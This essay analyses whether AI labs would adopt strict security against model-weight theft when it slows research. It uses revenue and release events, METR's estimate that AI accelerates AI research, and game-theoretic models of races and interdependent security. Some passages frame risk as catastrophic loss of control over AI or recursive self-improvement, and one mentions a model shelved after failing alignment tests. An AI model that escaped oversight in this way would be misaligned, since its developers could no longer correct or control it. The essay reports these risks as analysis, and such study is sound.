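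Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of the model's hacking ability, giving access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It launched a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, so most customers waited about two months. The wait does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. *Fortune*, citing Anthropic's November securities filing, reported that revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and about 47 percent in the third, when it reached $17 billion. These figures imply revenue of roughly $12 billion in the second quarter, up from less than $5 billion in the first.

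Growth of 144 percent was fast even for Anthropic. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the company's growth at about tenfold a year, or 78 percent a quarter, and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold a year. Investors did not seem discouraged. They had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that a new funding round would value it at around $900 billion. These figures rule out a collapse, but they don't show that the restriction cost nothing, because sales might have grown faster without it.

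One reason may be that Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait. An Epoch AI review in June found the model about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. A two-month wait is a modest part of that lead, but the lead was in only one ability, and customers buy models for many others.

The same revenue figures suggest that buyers do little to reward good security. Anthropic accidentally revealed information about Mythos Preview in March and exposed the source code of Claude Code later that month. The reported breach through a contractor followed in April. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. A lab that tightened its security could hardly count on winning enough extra customers to make up for the delay.

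The second interruption began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department allowed them back on 1 July. Almost all of those 19 days fell in the quarter when revenue grew by 144 percent. Growth slowed in the next quarter, after the models had returned. Some customers may have moved to other suppliers after learning that a model could be withdrawn suddenly, but Anthropic was twelve times larger than a year earlier and its growth would probably have slowed anyway. The public accounts don't show how much each effect contributed to the slowdown.

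OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but voluntarily shelved it because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra kept the highest score on Epoch's index until Fable 5.2 appeared on 9 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra matched the new top score about a week later. On that measure, skipping the release left OpenAI without the top score for little more than a week. Rankings vary, however, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own index in November. The number of customers OpenAI lost is not public.

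None of these labs delayed a model to protect its own weights. Anthropic was worried about what users might do with Mythos Preview, the government imposed the June withdrawal, and OpenAI objected to the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra. More importantly, all three events kept a finished model from customers, and none is known to have stopped the lab's research. A lab can usually keep using an unreleased model to write code and plan experiments. Strict security would affect the research itself, every day, for as long as the rules lasted. The cases show that a strong lab can survive weeks or even a couple of months without its best product on general sale, but they are weak evidence about a lab that becomes permanently slower than its rivals.

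### Why a month now costs more

A month's delay sets a lab further behind when all labs are developing faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff examined performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

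METR's estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR says the drop to 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

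The table applies some of these multiples to Epoch's 14 points a year. It is only illustrative, because Epoch's average already includes part of the faster period and METR's main figure concerns one company.

| Pace of progress | Points lost per month of delay | Value of a five-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 1.2 | 4.3 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 | 3.1 months |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.2 | 2.3 months |
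| 2.8 times as fast | 3.3 | 1.5 months |

A lab that stands still for a month while its rivals move at 1.9 times the earlier pace loses almost as much ground as it would once have lost in two months. The pace may rise further. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this, as Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

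Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, several months before the faster period began, so security at that level is evidently compatible with very fast research. But ASL-3 is far weaker than the proposed SL5 measures, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved without it.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks that some insights would help its competitors. That gives it a commercial reason to protect them whether or not any other lab does the same.

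METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If this is right, AI is helping researchers enormously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve by more than twice its old rate for overall progress to double. For example, if software used to supply half of the progress, its contribution must triple. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

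software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment computing power^0.5.

Making software progress two to three times faster through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because improvements get harder once the easiest are made. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

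Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration comes from AI. A lab whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. Using a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in *training* computing power does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the computing power used for experiments.

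The disagreement matters for security because most strict rules take up researchers' time but leave the chips running. Under Cotra's formula, a rule that cut researchers' effective labour by a fifth would reduce software progress by about 11 percent, or 12 percent with Tadepalli's exponents. If the chips were also idle a fifth of the time, the loss would be 20 percent.

Restricting researchers' use of AI would slow progress much more than a four-hour wait for code approval, which would cut it by 14 percent. If AI multiplies researchers' labour by ten, halving that help would cut software progress by 29 percent under Cotra's formula, and removing it would cut progress by 68 percent. A lab that tightens security would have to let its researchers keep working with its strongest models inside the secure environment, as the draft SL5 standard is meant to allow. Otherwise, a rival with looser rules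 could overtake it in months.

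## Models of a race in which care costs speed

Even if strict security slows a lab and makes it fall behind its rivals, the lab might still adopt it if theft is likely enough or would do the lab enough harm. The choice also depends on what the lab expects its rivals to do. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this kind of choice, but most concern accidents, such as losing control of a powerful AI system, so their results need some adapting before they apply to theft.

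### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *x* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *x* − *q*, builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The variable *e*, called enmity, is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

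Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and that all teams start at the same safety level. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *qe* more to it than losing, so it gains *εqe*/*μ*. But it also runs an extra risk *ε* of disaster in the one case in *n* in which it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, at

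*q* = *μ* / (*en*), or at complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*.

When two teams compete with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives results from their formulas for a race with *e* = 1.

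| Teams | *μ* | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to make up for it, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has to cut them to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

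These results depend on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that each point of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one point. If it lowered the score by *k* points instead, dividing every score by *k* would leave the ranking unchanged, so the race would be the same as before with *μ*/*k* in place of *μ*. In the race between two teams with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.75 reduces the chance of disaster from 50 to 33 percent. At *k* = 0.5 both teams choose complete safety and the danger disappears. The model's prediction therefore depends heavily on *k*, which can be determined only from evidence about real labs.

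The model also describes a single race in which only the winner's precautions matter. This is a poor fit for theft, since a spy might gain just as much by stealing the AI system that came second.

### A payoff table for hardening

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let a race run over many rounds. In each round two labs share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. A safe lab pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1. An unsafe lab pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*, but has some chance *p* of a setback that wipes out its payoff. Han and colleagues added a prize for finishing first and a chance that unsafe labs get caught. Leaving both out for now, and reading "safe" as hardened and the setback as theft, gives these payoffs to a lab per round:

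| | Rival hardens | Rival does not harden |
|---|---|---|
| Lab hardens | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Lab does not harden | (1 − *p*) × *sb*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *p*) × *b*/2 |

Han and colleagues often used *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. At that value of *s*, a hardened lab works at two-thirds of its rival's speed. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses payoffs with the same four base numbers in a game for human and AI players.

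| | Rival hardens | Rival does not harden |
|---|---|---|
| Lab hardens | 1 | 0.6 |
| Lab does not harden | 2.4(1 − *p*) | 2(1 − *p*) |

Three comparisons settle what the labs will do. The labs are jointly better off if both harden when

1 > 2(1 − *p*), so when *p* > 0.5.

A lab whose rival hardens does better to harden as well when

1 > 2.4(1 − *p*), so when *p* > 1 − 1/2.4 ≈ 0.583.

A lab whose rival does not harden does better to harden alone when

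0.6 > 2(1 − *p*), so when *p* > 0.7.

| Chance of theft | What the labs do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Neither hardens, and both are better off that way |
| 0.5 to 0.583 | Neither hardens, although both would gain if both did |
| 0.583 to 0.7 | Each hardens if it expects the other to |
| Above 0.7 | Each hardens whatever the other does |

When *p* is between 0.5 and 0.583, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating but both would gain if both cooperated. At *p* = 0.55, for example, two hardened labs get 1 each and two unhardened labs get 0.9 each, but a lab that secretly drops its security while its rival stays hardened gets 1.08. A promise to stay hardened is therefore not enough, because each lab would want to break it.

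At *p* = 0.65 the same lab would get only 0.84 by dropping its security, so it would rather keep its promise. It would still not harden first, because it would get 0.6 by hardening alone and 0.7 if neither lab hardened. The labs therefore need assurance about each other more than they need penalties. A lab that thought its rival was as likely to harden as not would harden if *p* were above 0.636, because the payoffs in the first row would then add up to more than those in the second.

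These thresholds are high because hardening in the example costs half of a lab's equal share of the market. If *c* were 0.2, the thresholds would fall to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.3. The comparison counts only the labs' own payoffs. If each theft also caused the public a loss of 2, hardening by both labs would be better for society above *p* = 0.25, but the labs' own thresholds would not change.

### What the speed cost contributes

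In general, both labs are better off hardened when *p* exceeds 2*c*/*b*. A lab hardens beside a hardened rival when *p* exceeds

1 − (*s* + 1)(*b* − 2*c*) / (2*sb*),

and beside an unhardened one when *p* exceeds

1 − 2/(*s* + 1) + 2*c*/*b*.

If hardening does not slow a lab down, *s* is 1 and all three thresholds equal 2*c*/*b*. Each lab then hardens exactly when it would be jointly better for both to do so, so there is no collective-action problem. A large security bill therefore creates a dilemma only if hardening also slows research or if theft harms others.

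The table varies the speed cost while holding *b* = 4 and *c* = 1. It includes the earlier examples in which a four-hour approval delayed either every experiment or one in five.

| Speed lost by hardening | *s* | Prisoner's dilemma | Each hardens if the other does | Each hardens anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Never | Never | Above 0.5 |
| 3% (one experiment in five waits) | 1.03 | 0.5 to 0.508 | 0.508 to 0.516 | Above 0.516 |
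| 14% (every experiment waits) | 1.17 | 0.5 to 0.536 | 0.536 to 0.577 | Above 0.577 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 0.5 to 0.583 | 0.583 to 0.7 | Above 0.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.625 to 0.833 | Above 0.833 |

If strict security slows development by 3 percent, there is almost no room for a dilemma, partly because a slightly slower lab loses only a little market share. Well-designed security could therefore achieve much of what people expect from an agreement between labs. The result is very different when the first lab to finish takes everything.

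### If the winner takes all

Han and colleagues also considered a final prize so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Two equally fast labs split the prize, and a faster lab takes all of it from a slower one. An unhardened lab also finishes sooner, which makes the prize worth *s* times as much per unit of time. With *s* = 1.5, and counting one full prize at normal speed as 1, the payoffs become:

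| | Rival hardens | Rival does not harden |
|---|---|---|
| Lab hardens | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lab does not harden | 1.5(1 − *p*) | 0.75(1 − *p*) |

Both labs are now better off if both harden when *p* exceeds one-third. A lab whose rival hardens will do the same only when *p* exceeds two-thirds. A lab whose rival does not harden never gains by hardening, unless theft is certain, because second place is worth nothing. This is the strongest version of the argument that no single lab will put itself at a disadvantage. It holds however little hardening slows a lab, since any delay loses the lab a prize it would otherwise have shared.

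In Han and colleagues' simulations, labs tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more. In a race between two labs, unsafe behaviour spreads when *p* is below about 0.78, even though both labs would be better off being safe once *p* exceeds 0.33. With five labs, that threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because one careless lab is enough to win the race. Below 0.33, forcing labs to be careful would make them worse off, because it would delay a prize they would probably have won safely anyway. Han and colleagues therefore warn against regulating before anyone knows how high the risk is.

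### When labs can respond to each other

A lab in a long race can also harden for as long as its rival does, and stop if the rival stops. In the version without a final prize, a lab that breaks this arrangement earns 2.4(1 − *p*) for one round and 2(1 − *p*) in every round after that, while a lab that keeps to it earns 1 per round. If the race is long enough, keeping to it earns more whenever *p* is above 0.5, so the prisoner's dilemma between 0.5 and 0.583 disappears.

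Han and colleagues found that this conditional strategy could do well against a careless one at even lower risks, as long as they exceeded 0.25. But their payoffs leave out the risk that a conditional lab runs once it becomes careless. Adding that risk moves the threshold back to 0.5.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reached a similar result with a more detailed model. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

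The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the average rate of disaster that the firms would face if they raced. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace permanently. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a safe pace is stable and an all-out race is not. Between these limits, the safe pace and the race are both stable. Both firms would then prefer the safe pace, but neither can achieve it just by slowing down, because a rival that keeps racing would take the lead. If *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

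The lower limit is also the point at which the two firms jointly prefer the safe pace to the race, so firms that see each other's progress immediately can sustain restraint whenever it benefits both. Secrecy makes this harder, because if a firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay *L*, the rival can cheat and build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before anyone responds. With *g* = 0.5 and a delay of six months, that lead equals three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, the firms cannot sustain the safe pace if the delay is long enough.

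Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps. The results are compatible because the models differ in what players learn and when they can act. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, so the information can only tempt or frighten them into taking less care. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn what their rivals are doing and can still respond. A lab would benefit most from knowing whether its rivals have hardened their security. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could track what labs develop internally. An evaluator might similarly confirm a lab's security level without publishing how the lab achieves it.

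However, quick confirmation of what a rival has done can also encourage a firm to let the rival act first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms whose only choice is when to stop development permanently. When risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does, but would prefer to stop second, after seeing that the rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make waiting so attractive that an early stop by both firms is no longer stable, until detection becomes fast enough to make it stable again. If firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster occurs. Labs might likewise put off years of preparation for strict security until a rival has adopted it.

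In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused. Firms would say this whether they faced a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, so the remarks do not show which one the labs face.

### How hard competition pushes

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers, in shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent at full speed. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Gan defines a catastrophe as a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, which excludes theft.

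Gan's race is not winner-takes-all, since labs keep some value whether they win or lose. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize by about 1.08 against each rival. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

Gan then asks how much another month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab accepts it. If one rule binds all three labs, delay costs them only the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent, because somebody will still win the prize. A lab acting alone bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, so the reduction has to be three times as large, or 0.75 percent. It also fears for the prize, which adds 7.5 percentage points. In symbols, the hurdle for each of *N* racing labs is

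*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%,

where *r* is the discount rate, *κ* measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake.

| Arrangement | Computing power for research | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
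| They race, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One rule binds all three labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The common rule almost stops research, but makes the period only about four times as long. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot. Research also has diminishing returns, and a lab that halves its research share takes 22 months instead of 18.

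Gan attributes the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule to two forces, the contest for the prize and the shared hazard. The contest's share of the gap depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap, but if the shared hazard goes first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a lab that bears only a third of the hazard has more reason to chase the prize.

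If a single lab cuts its research share to the level set by the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is only 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the rule binds every lab.

In Gan's model, full publication works just as well as a rule does. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so the lab would weigh the full hazard of speed against its full benefit. Gan's proof assumes that publication is complete and immediate, and it leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings. Publication is close to useless for a lab worried about state attackers, because it gives away the algorithmic insights that security is meant to protect.

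### How far Gan's numbers can carry an argument

The direction of Gan's main result follows from the mathematics. If a month of delay reduces the hazard more when labs are moving faster, competing labs will move faster than a common rule would allow. The size of the effect depends on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also imposed the 50 percent research share and then chose the strength of the contest that would produce it. Gan therefore assumed the 18-month race and calculated the 69 months. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would spend 8 percent on research, take 29 months and face a 49 percent chance of catastrophe.

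A lower risk also reduces how much of the gap the contest explains. When Gan set the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the contest's average share fell from 65 to 44 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, can reproduce the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although these do not assume a full-speed race, which would presumably be more dangerous.

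The 69-month figure is also not a forecast of what a security floor would do, because Gan's common rule limits speed directly. A security floor would require protection, and any delay would be a side effect.

The model is more useful for working out when a lab would harden its security for its own sake, which Gan does not address. A month of delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75 percent, with 0.25 from discounting and 2.5 from worse odds of winning the prize. The lab would therefore accept a month's delay if hardening reduced its own chance of losing everything to theft by about 3 percentage points. For a hazard that it shares equally with two other labs, it would need a much larger reduction of 8.3 percent. The share of the damage from theft that falls on the lab itself may therefore matter as much as the delay.

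### More labs, and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed and the danger rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out still suffers if another causes a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

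The effect of extra money on safety changes at the same critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of the money on precautions. This gives some support to proposals such as Nevo's for public spending on secure hardware and facilities, at least while there are only a few frontier labs. Money restricted to security should be safer still, since labs cannot spend it directly on speed.

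Whether more competitors always make things worse depends on the model. In Gan's model, the labs' research share rises from 11 percent with two labs to 95 percent with four, but that calculation divides a given hazard among more labs. If each lab instead brings its own fixed hazard, research shares can fall as labs join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Polborn (2025) had earlier studied a contest in which extra players make everyone less reckless and the main danger comes from having any competitor at all. The number of labs is therefore a poor guide to the risk without knowing whether they share one hazard or each add their own.

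The models also disagree about whether a lab can slow its rivals by setting an example. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one firm can credibly commit to being slower and safer, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may gain. In Gan's model, a small step back by one of *N* labs makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value a lab keeps regardless. With three labs, the prize has to be more than three times that value. Gan set it at exactly three times, so rivals do not respond to a small step back, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. Nobody has measured this ratio, so a lab that hopes to lead by example can't be sure its rivals would slow down.

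### Which version resembles the AI industry

Today's market looks more like a series of races in which labs share the income than a single winner-take-all race, since the leader on public benchmarks changes quickly and Anthropic kept growing while access to its best model was restricted. Under these conditions, a slowdown of a few percent should not stop a lab from tightening its security if it thinks theft would do it a lot of harm.

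The labs may expect the market to change. If AI soon does most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up, and second place might then be worth very little. A manager who believes this will act as if that were already true, regardless of current sales, and will not want to tighten security unless rivals do too.

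## How one lab's weak security affects the others

Theft leaves a lab with its model but gives someone else a copy, whereas carelessness in most race models leads to a destructive accident. The thief needs only one copy and may not care whose it is. If five labs have models of similar strength and four have excellent security, a spy service can still get what it wants from the fifth.

Weak security at one lab can also hurt labs that handle their own models well, because theft gives the model's capabilities to a new competitor. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a state that steals weights skips the research behind them, could erase years of technological advantage, and would intensify the race. The new competitor may also be less careful than the lab it robbed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves do not face the legal, commercial and reputational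 pressures that restrain a model's developer. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish adds that a government desperate enough to steal a model is unlikely to follow the developer's safety plans, most of which require a lot of caution.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Past cases therefore cannot show how often attacks succeed, so the probabilities below are only illustrative.

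### Bags from other airlines

In *Interdependent Security* (2002), Kunreuther and Heal asked whether firms invest enough in protection when their safety also depends on what others do. Their main example is airline luggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it also carries bags from connecting flights and usually has no time to screen those. The bag containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 came from Malta by way of Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

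Suppose there are two airlines, and each would lose *L* if a bomb exploded on one of its planes. An airline that does not screen has a probability *p* of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability *q* of passing one to the other airline. Screening costs *c* and removes both dangers. A second bomb does no further damage. The expected cost to an airline is then:

| | Other airline screens | Other airline does not screen |
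|---|---|---|
| Airline screens | *c* | *c* + *qL* |
| Airline does not screen | *pL* | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* |

If the other airline screens, screening is worthwhile when *c* is below *pL*. If the other airline does not screen, *c* has to be below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. The second limit is lower because a bomb from the other airline might destroy the plane anyway, in which case screening would have saved nothing.

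Kunreuther and Heal give an example with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 185. Screening is worthwhile for an airline if it costs less than 200 when the other airline screens, or less than 180 when the other doesn't. At 185, each therefore screens only if it expects the other to. If both screen, each pays 185. If neither does, each has an expected loss of 280, but an airline that started screening alone would have an expected total cost of 285. Both may therefore go without screening, even though each would be 95 better off if both screened. If screening cost between 200 and 280, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither would screen even if it knew the other would.

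A much smaller fine would solve the first problem than the second. When screening costs 185, a fine of just over 5 for not screening is enough to make each airline screen, whatever the other does. When it costs 250, the fine would have to exceed 70.

An AI lab with weak security can endanger others, because an intruder may use one organisation to reach another. Ladish describes how Chinese spies stole plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure companies that worked on the aircraft, then using that access to get into others. Labs that share contractors, cloud providers or software suppliers run the same risk.

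But a theft from one lab can harm the others even if the intruder never gets any further, because the stolen model becomes a competitor to all of them. This makes the number of labs important. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so the more airlines there are, the less likely any one of them is to receive it. A computer virus can damage every machine on a network. Kunreuther and Heal calculate the expected harm to one protected firm when the other *n* − 1 are unprotected:

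airlines: [1 − (1 − *q*/(*n* − 1))^(*n*−1)]*L*

computers: [1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n*−1)]*L*

With two firms and the numbers above, both formulas give 100. With ten firms, the airline formula gives 96 and the computer formula gives 613. A stolen model is more like the computer virus, since the same copy can harm everyone. A careful lab gains less from its effort as the number of careless labs grows.

### Two labs and a weakest link

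Suppose a state attacks two labs with equally good models. Each attack has a 60 percent chance of success against an unhardened lab and a 10 percent chance against a hardened one, and the two outcomes are independent. The state obtains a model unless both attacks fail.

| Labs that harden | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% |
| One | 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 64% |
| Both | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% |

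The first lab to tighten its security lowers the chance of a leak by 20 percentage points, and the second lowers it by 45. The first reduction is smaller because one lab's effort makes no difference when the other leaks anyway, which happens 60 percent of the time if the other lab has weak security and 10 percent of the time if it has tightened it.

If labs care about preventing a leak from any lab, each has more reason to strengthen its security when its rival does. Vaccination often works the opposite way, as Kunreuther and Heal note, because a person has less reason to get vaccinated when everyone nearby already is.

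In the extreme case, only the worst-protected lab counts. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described public goods whose total supply is the smallest individual contribution,

*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, ..., *x*ₙ),

rather than the sum. A sea wall built by several landowners is one example, since the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Hirshleifer contrasted this with a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution matters.

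The chance of a leak would depend only on the less secure lab if both attacks relied on the same hidden flaw, perhaps because the labs use the same software. If an attack that gets into a hardened lab always gets into an unhardened one too, the chance of a leak is 60 percent when neither lab hardens, still 60 percent when only one does, and 10 percent when both do. Real labs probably fall between this case and full independence.

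The weakest-link rule leaves little room for free riding, since no lab can rely on another's stronger security. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed experimentally the prediction that people free-ride least under this rule and most under the best-shot rule. AI security involves both. Running a secure facility is close to a weakest-link contribution, so labs might match each other's security if each trusts the rest to do the same. Inventing a secure chip or a better monitoring tool is a best-shot contribution, because one good design can serve every lab. Each lab is then tempted to let another pay for the invention, which further supports the kind of public funding Nevo proposes.

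### How many labs have to go first

With five labs and the same probabilities, the first few to harden achieve very little.

| Labs already hardened | Chance of at least one leak | Reduction if one more hardens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 97.7% | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 94.8% | 6.5 points |
| 3 | 88.3% | 14.6 points |
| 4 | 73.8% | 32.8 points |
| 5 | 41.0% | – |

Suppose there are five labs, a leak at any one of them costs every lab 100, and hardening costs a lab 10. The first, second and third labs to harden would each gain less from the reduced risk than they paid. Once three labs had hardened, the fourth would gain 14.6 by hardening, and the fifth would gain even more. Heal and Kunreuther, in *Interdependent Security: A General Model*, call the smallest group that can lead the rest to follow the minimum critical coalition, and they show that it is also the cheapest group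 to persuade. In this example, an agreement among three labs would be enough to bring in the other two.

If hardening cost 5 instead of 10, two labs would be enough. Cheaper security therefore reduces both the number of labs that need persuading and how much persuasion each one needs.

The last row of the table shows that even if all five labs harden, a determined state still has a 41 percent chance of stealing a model from at least one of them. One response would be to keep the most dangerous models in fewer places. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers the most extreme version of this, a merger of all Western projects. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks. In the example, a merger would reduce the risk only if the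 state had less than a 41 percent chance of stealing a model from the merged project. Forethought thinks it unclear whether a merger would make theft less likely, and on balance opposes one because it would concentrate too much power.

### If the attacker moves to the softer lab

A state that can run only one operation has to choose which lab to attack. If neither lab has hardened its security, the operation succeeds 60 percent of the time. As in the weakest-link case, hardening only one lab doesn't lower the chance of a leak, because the state attacks the other. If both labs have hardened, the operation succeeds 10 percent of the time.

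However, hardening greatly benefits the lab itself. If the attacker had been choosing between the two labs at random, each lab's own risk was 30 percent. When one lab hardens, its risk drops to zero and the other's doubles to 60 percent. Kunreuther and Heal describe the same effect with burglar alarms. A house with a visible alarm is safer partly because the burglar robs a neighbour instead.

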